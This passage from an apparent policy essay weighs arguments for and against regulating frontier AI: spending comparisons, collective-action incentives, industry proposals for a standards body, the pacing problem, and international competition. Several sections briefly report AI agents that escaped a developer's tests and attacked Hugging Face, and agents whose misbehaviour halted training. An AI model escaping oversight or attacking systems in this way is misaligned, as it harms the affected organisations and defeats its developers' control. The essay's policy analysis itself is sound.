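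The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Inventing a method can be quick, but turning it into products takes longer, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because people want evidence that a system is reliable before they depend on it. If this is right, societies will have time to notice and correct problems.

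Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model safe by itself, because safety depends on how people use it. A model asked to write a persuasive email often has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They therefore prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whatever its source. They warn that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

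Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run hospitals or power grids unsupervised, but it protects much less against agents that escape from a developer's own tests. Nobody had put the agents that attacked Hugging Face in charge of anything, and no customer had adopted the unreleased model behind most of the attack. The two authors' view of the consequences is better supported, since Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself.

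A government that accepted their argument would spend more on defence and less on restricting models, but it would still have a lot to do. They themselves want better monitoring of how AI fails, and old servers like the one that held Australia's Medicare statistics need to be repaired.

### What governments spend, and what to compare it with

Critics often compare public spending on AI safety with private spending on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. That is about $72,500 for every dollar of CAISSI's $10 million. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans.

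The ratio is striking but not very informative. Capital spending does not measure danger, and it pays for buildings, chips and power supplies, many of which serve ordinary cloud customers. If the four companies doubled their spending on data centres, the ratio would halve, even if testers had the same number of models to examine. The four do not include Anthropic or OpenAI, which rent computing power from some of them. CAISI is only one of several American bodies that work on AI safety, and the budget for the National Security Agency's classified tests is unknown.

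A fairer comparison is with the budgets of public bodies that oversee other dangerous technologies. The figures below for the three older regulators are approximate and come from their 2024 budgets.

| Body | What it oversees | Annual budget | Multiple of CAISSI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Frontier models (testing only) | $10 million | 1 |
| AISI, Britain | Frontier models (testing only) | About £66 million | About 8 |
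| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reactors and nuclear materials | About $940 million | About 94 |
| US Federal Aviation Administration, safety staff | Aircraft, airlines and pilots | About $1.7 billion | About 170 |
| US Food and Drug Administration, human medicines | Medicines | Over $2 billion | Over 200 |

This comparison is also biased, because the older bodies license, inspect and punish, which takes many more people than testing does, and they supervise far more companies. But the United States has fewer than 100 working reactors, so the nuclear regulator spends roughly $10 million per reactor, though some of that money goes to overseeing fuel plants and medical isotopes. CAISI has roughly $10 million for all of frontier AI.

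Governments could close much of this gap without spending taxpayers' money. The nuclear regulator recovers most of its budget from the companies it oversees, and the medicines regulator also relies heavily on fees. Frontier developers could easily afford similar fees.

Budgets also don't measure what officials can achieve by putting direct pressure on companies. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic suspend its newest models. It also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. These interventions probably cost very little, but officials lifted both within weeks after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer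 and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

### Whether existing law is enough

Some opponents of new laws reply that governments already regulate AI extensively through laws that do not mention it. Laws against fraud and employment discrimination, for example, apply whether or not the offender uses AI. AEI's *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* counts more than 500 advisories, notices and other actions by which the federal government has extended its authority over AI. It recommends filling any gaps in consumer protection and discrimination law instead of writing new AI statutes. Technology Liberation Front's *Is AI Really an Unregulated Wild West?* (2023) goes further and asks whether some agencies already regulate automated systems too much.

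For many everyday uses of AI, this is a good argument. A separate AI law can duplicate an older one, and a company then has to work out which applies. But many of those 500 actions concern subjects such as lending or advertising, and a large number would not make a frontier developer any safer.

Ramzanali and Lenhart call the habit of relying on laws written for other purposes "regulatory debt". They borrow the idea from programmers, who sometimes meet a deadline by patching old code, which makes every new feature harder to add later. Their main example is privacy. Congress passed narrow laws after particular scandals, but no general privacy law for companies. One of the narrow laws covers video rental records, and was passed after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency instead of more piecemeal fixes.

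The Medicare breach shows the same problem in AI safety, because the laws against break-ins did not require OpenAI to report it. The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company too little reason to avoid damage that would bankrupt it several times over, because it cannot pay more than it owns.

Insurance could help, because insurers would charge careless developers more. But a piece in Fortune (August 2026) argued that insurers cannot properly price catastrophic AI risks because no trusted third party evaluates those risks. Requiring developers by law to accept independent evaluation would therefore make existing liability law work better.

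### Why developers might not police themselves

A developer that delays a model to test it more thoroughly may lose customers to one that does not. Economists call this a collective action problem because every company would be better off if all were careful, but each has a reason not to be.

In a simple example, two developers each choose whether to test a new model for three more months or rush it out. If both test, each gains 12. If both rush, each gains only 10, because accidents damage trust in the whole industry. If one rushes while the other tests, the first gains 15 and the second 5. Each developer does better by rushing whatever its rival does, because it gains 15 instead of 12 if the rival tests, and 10 instead of 5 if the rival rushes. So both rush, although both would gain more if both tested. With a fine of 6 for rushing, a developer that rushes gains only 9 if its rival tests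 and 4 if its rival rushes, so testing is the better choice in both cases.

The numbers are invented, but Anthropic has described its own position in similar terms. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, it said it had not felt that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

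The best reply is that companies sometimes hold back. Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks in November, and OpenAI stopped some training after its agents misbehaved. Companies have to protect their reputations and recruit staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies take much more interest in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He calls this a "race to the top".

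Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the effect is real. But he argues that Anthropic has more influence on safety when it leads, and that to lead it must build more powerful models, which pushes its rivals to do the same. He also considers Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate".

Voluntary promises can also prepare the way for laws. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that early airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and that formal aviation rules later built on them. Regulators learned which practices worked before requiring them. Something similar has begun in AI, as Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart.

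The aviation example, though, supports the charge of neglect as much as it answers it. Airlines' promises became reliable once a regulator could ground an aircraft, so a government that leaves AI developers' promises voluntary for years has stopped partway through the process Wildeford describes.

### The industry's own calls for regulation

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work.

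The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they did not agree on what the tools should be. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that OpenAI's Joshua Achiam hoped the tools would not become excessive, and that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response.

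Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The industry would pay for most of it, and independent experts would sit on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

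In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for stronger rules based on the Federal Aviation Administration's. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

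In September he added a three-step plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, somewhat like the supervisors some bank regulators place in large banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The second step probably needs government help, because competitors who jointly decide to delay their products may break competition law.

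Many people suspect AI companies of asking for rules that suit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Google's June proposal is similar to Hassabis's, with a special organisation for frontier models and existing laws adapted for everything else. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* suggests that Google is helping to define which AI problems count.

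A leaked draft bill gave this suspicion some support. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic privately shared the draft with legislators, and that it would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Developers would have paid their own evaluators, and critics doubted that the government could ever meet the conditions for blocking a model. The draft went beyond what Anthropic had advocated publicly, and the company has promised to rewrite parts of it.

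An industry-funded regulator has a conflict of interest too. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares it with the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit this problem by giving public members a majority on its board. It also enforces laws that Congress passed, under the supervision of a government agency with nearly a century of experience. A similar body for AI would have no such laws or supervising agency unless Congress created them.

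Baird takes the companies' warnings as proof that the government must act, because industries do not usually lobby for their own regulation. But Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Smaller rivals complained that the law's advertising restrictions would protect the market leader. Cigarettes were deadly even though Philip Morris probably had a selfish motive for supporting regulation.

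The large AI companies do not all want the same thing either. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Legislators can accept the offer of regulation without accepting the companies' draft, as Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommends. It calls Hassabis's proposal "obviously self-serving" but argues that common standards are worth having if governments can enforce them. Now that some companies have called for regulation, a government can hardly claim that industry opposition left it no choice.

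### Acting too late and acting too early

Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, described the "pacing problem" in a 2011 book of that name, which he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He argued that law falls behind technology because legislators often write rules as if the technology will stay the same, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at changing those rules. The gap therefore grows even if technology advances at a constant speed.

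David Collingridge, a British scholar, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can control it fairly easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

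California's incident-reporting rule illustrates both ideas. Its definition of an incident is so narrow that it probably did not cover the Hugging Face attack, which happened six months after the rule took effect. Correcting the definition runs into the pacing problem. The law requires a state department to recommend updates to some of its definitions every year, starting in 2027, but the legislature must then pass an amendment, and developers keep releasing new agents in the meantime.

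Collingridge's dilemma explains the original mistake. Legislators wrote the rule in 2025, before anyone had seen such an attack. The narrow definition is now harder to change because developers have built their procedures around it and legislators elsewhere have used the California law as a model.

The risk of this kind of mistake is the main argument for waiting to regulate. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that the best policy comes from experience and that early regulation cuts that learning short. Wheeler (2026) in *Governing the AI Transition* considers legislating during a technological change important but risky, because lawmakers tend to define the future by what they already know.

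Amodei says that Anthropic has had this problem with its own safety policy. When the company sets a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the work, while some of the largest risks are not on the list. Laws are much harder to rewrite than company policies. For this reason he thought in 2023 and 2024 that strict rules might be premature, and Anthropic later supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding tests.

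The reply is that a government that only waits for evidence may never get it, because AI companies hold much of it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation before, notably over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. The paper sets out 15 regulatory goals to help governments identify and study AI risks, and finds that seven jurisdictions, including the United States, Britain, China and the EU, could all do more to meet them.

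Collingridge himself concluded that governments should prefer decisions they can easily reverse, not that they should wait. Incident reporting is easy to reverse. If the reports prove useless, the legislature can repeal the duty, and developers will have lost some staff time. A licensing agency is much harder to undo, because companies will have designed their products around its rules and its staff will defend it.

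His dilemma is therefore a reasonable argument for caution about licences in 2023, when models could do much less, but a poor argument against requiring reports, then or now. Early rules are also not always narrower than later ones, since California's vetoed 2024 bill defined incidents more broadly than the 2025 law.

### Whether rivals would gain

Governments also hesitate to regulate AI because they fear losing its development to other countries. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* lists this fear among the main reasons states talk about regulation more than they regulate. For the United States, the rival is China. Trump answered Amodei's call for a slower pace by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

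The argument is serious because a careful country that falls behind may have no influence over how others build AI. Amodei accepts much of it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he supports tighter controls on chip exports to China and better protection against model theft.

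How much a rival gains from a safety rule depends on the rule. If American developers were eight months ahead, a two-year pause would use up that lead three times over. A 30-day review before each release would delay sales by a month, but the developer could train its next model during the review, so the delays need not add up. They would start to add up if the reviewers had too few staff and a queue formed, which is another reason to fund them properly. A duty to report incidents within three days would cause almost no delay.

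Some safety rules would help the leading country. Developers required to protect their models' weights from thieves also protect them from foreign spies. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that many Americans do not trust AI and that only quick legislation can restore the trust American technology needs to flourish. Good products also earn trust, so "only" is too strong, but customers do avoid technology that frightens them.

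A similar fear is that companies will move abroad, but a developer that moved would still have to follow any rule covering every model sold in the country, unless it gave up its customers there. The United States and the EU are better protected than Britain because their markets are larger. The competition argument is therefore a strong objection to a pause by one country, but a weak one to most of the measures that legislators have seriously considered. China's behaviour does not settle the matter, because Beijing is drafting stricter rules while pushing AI into every industry.

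### Whether talk of catastrophe hides present harms

Other critics think governments worry about the wrong risks. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors wrote that the Future of Life Institute's pause letter focused on imaginary future systems and ignored the harm companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the internet with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. On this view, a government that hires experts on loss of control but lets landlords use software that unfairly rejects tenants is neglecting AI safety in the ordinary sense of the term.

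Some policy changes fit this complaint. Britain's testing institute dropped bias from its work, and the EU delayed its rules on recruitment software but not those on frontier models. But the EU gave practical reasons for the delay, unrelated to catastrophic risks. The US Congress, by contrast, has put present harms first, legislating on intimate images but not on frontier models.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 on survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. This does not prove that the same is true of legislators, who have too little time to consider every bill.

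Gebru and her co-authors asked for developers to disclose their training data and make synthetic media recognisable, and for companies to be accountable for what their products do. People who fear loss of control also want disclosure and accountability, although they would ask for different documents. The two groups compete more directly for money and expert staff, because an expert can't check recruitment software while testing whether models help with biological weapons.
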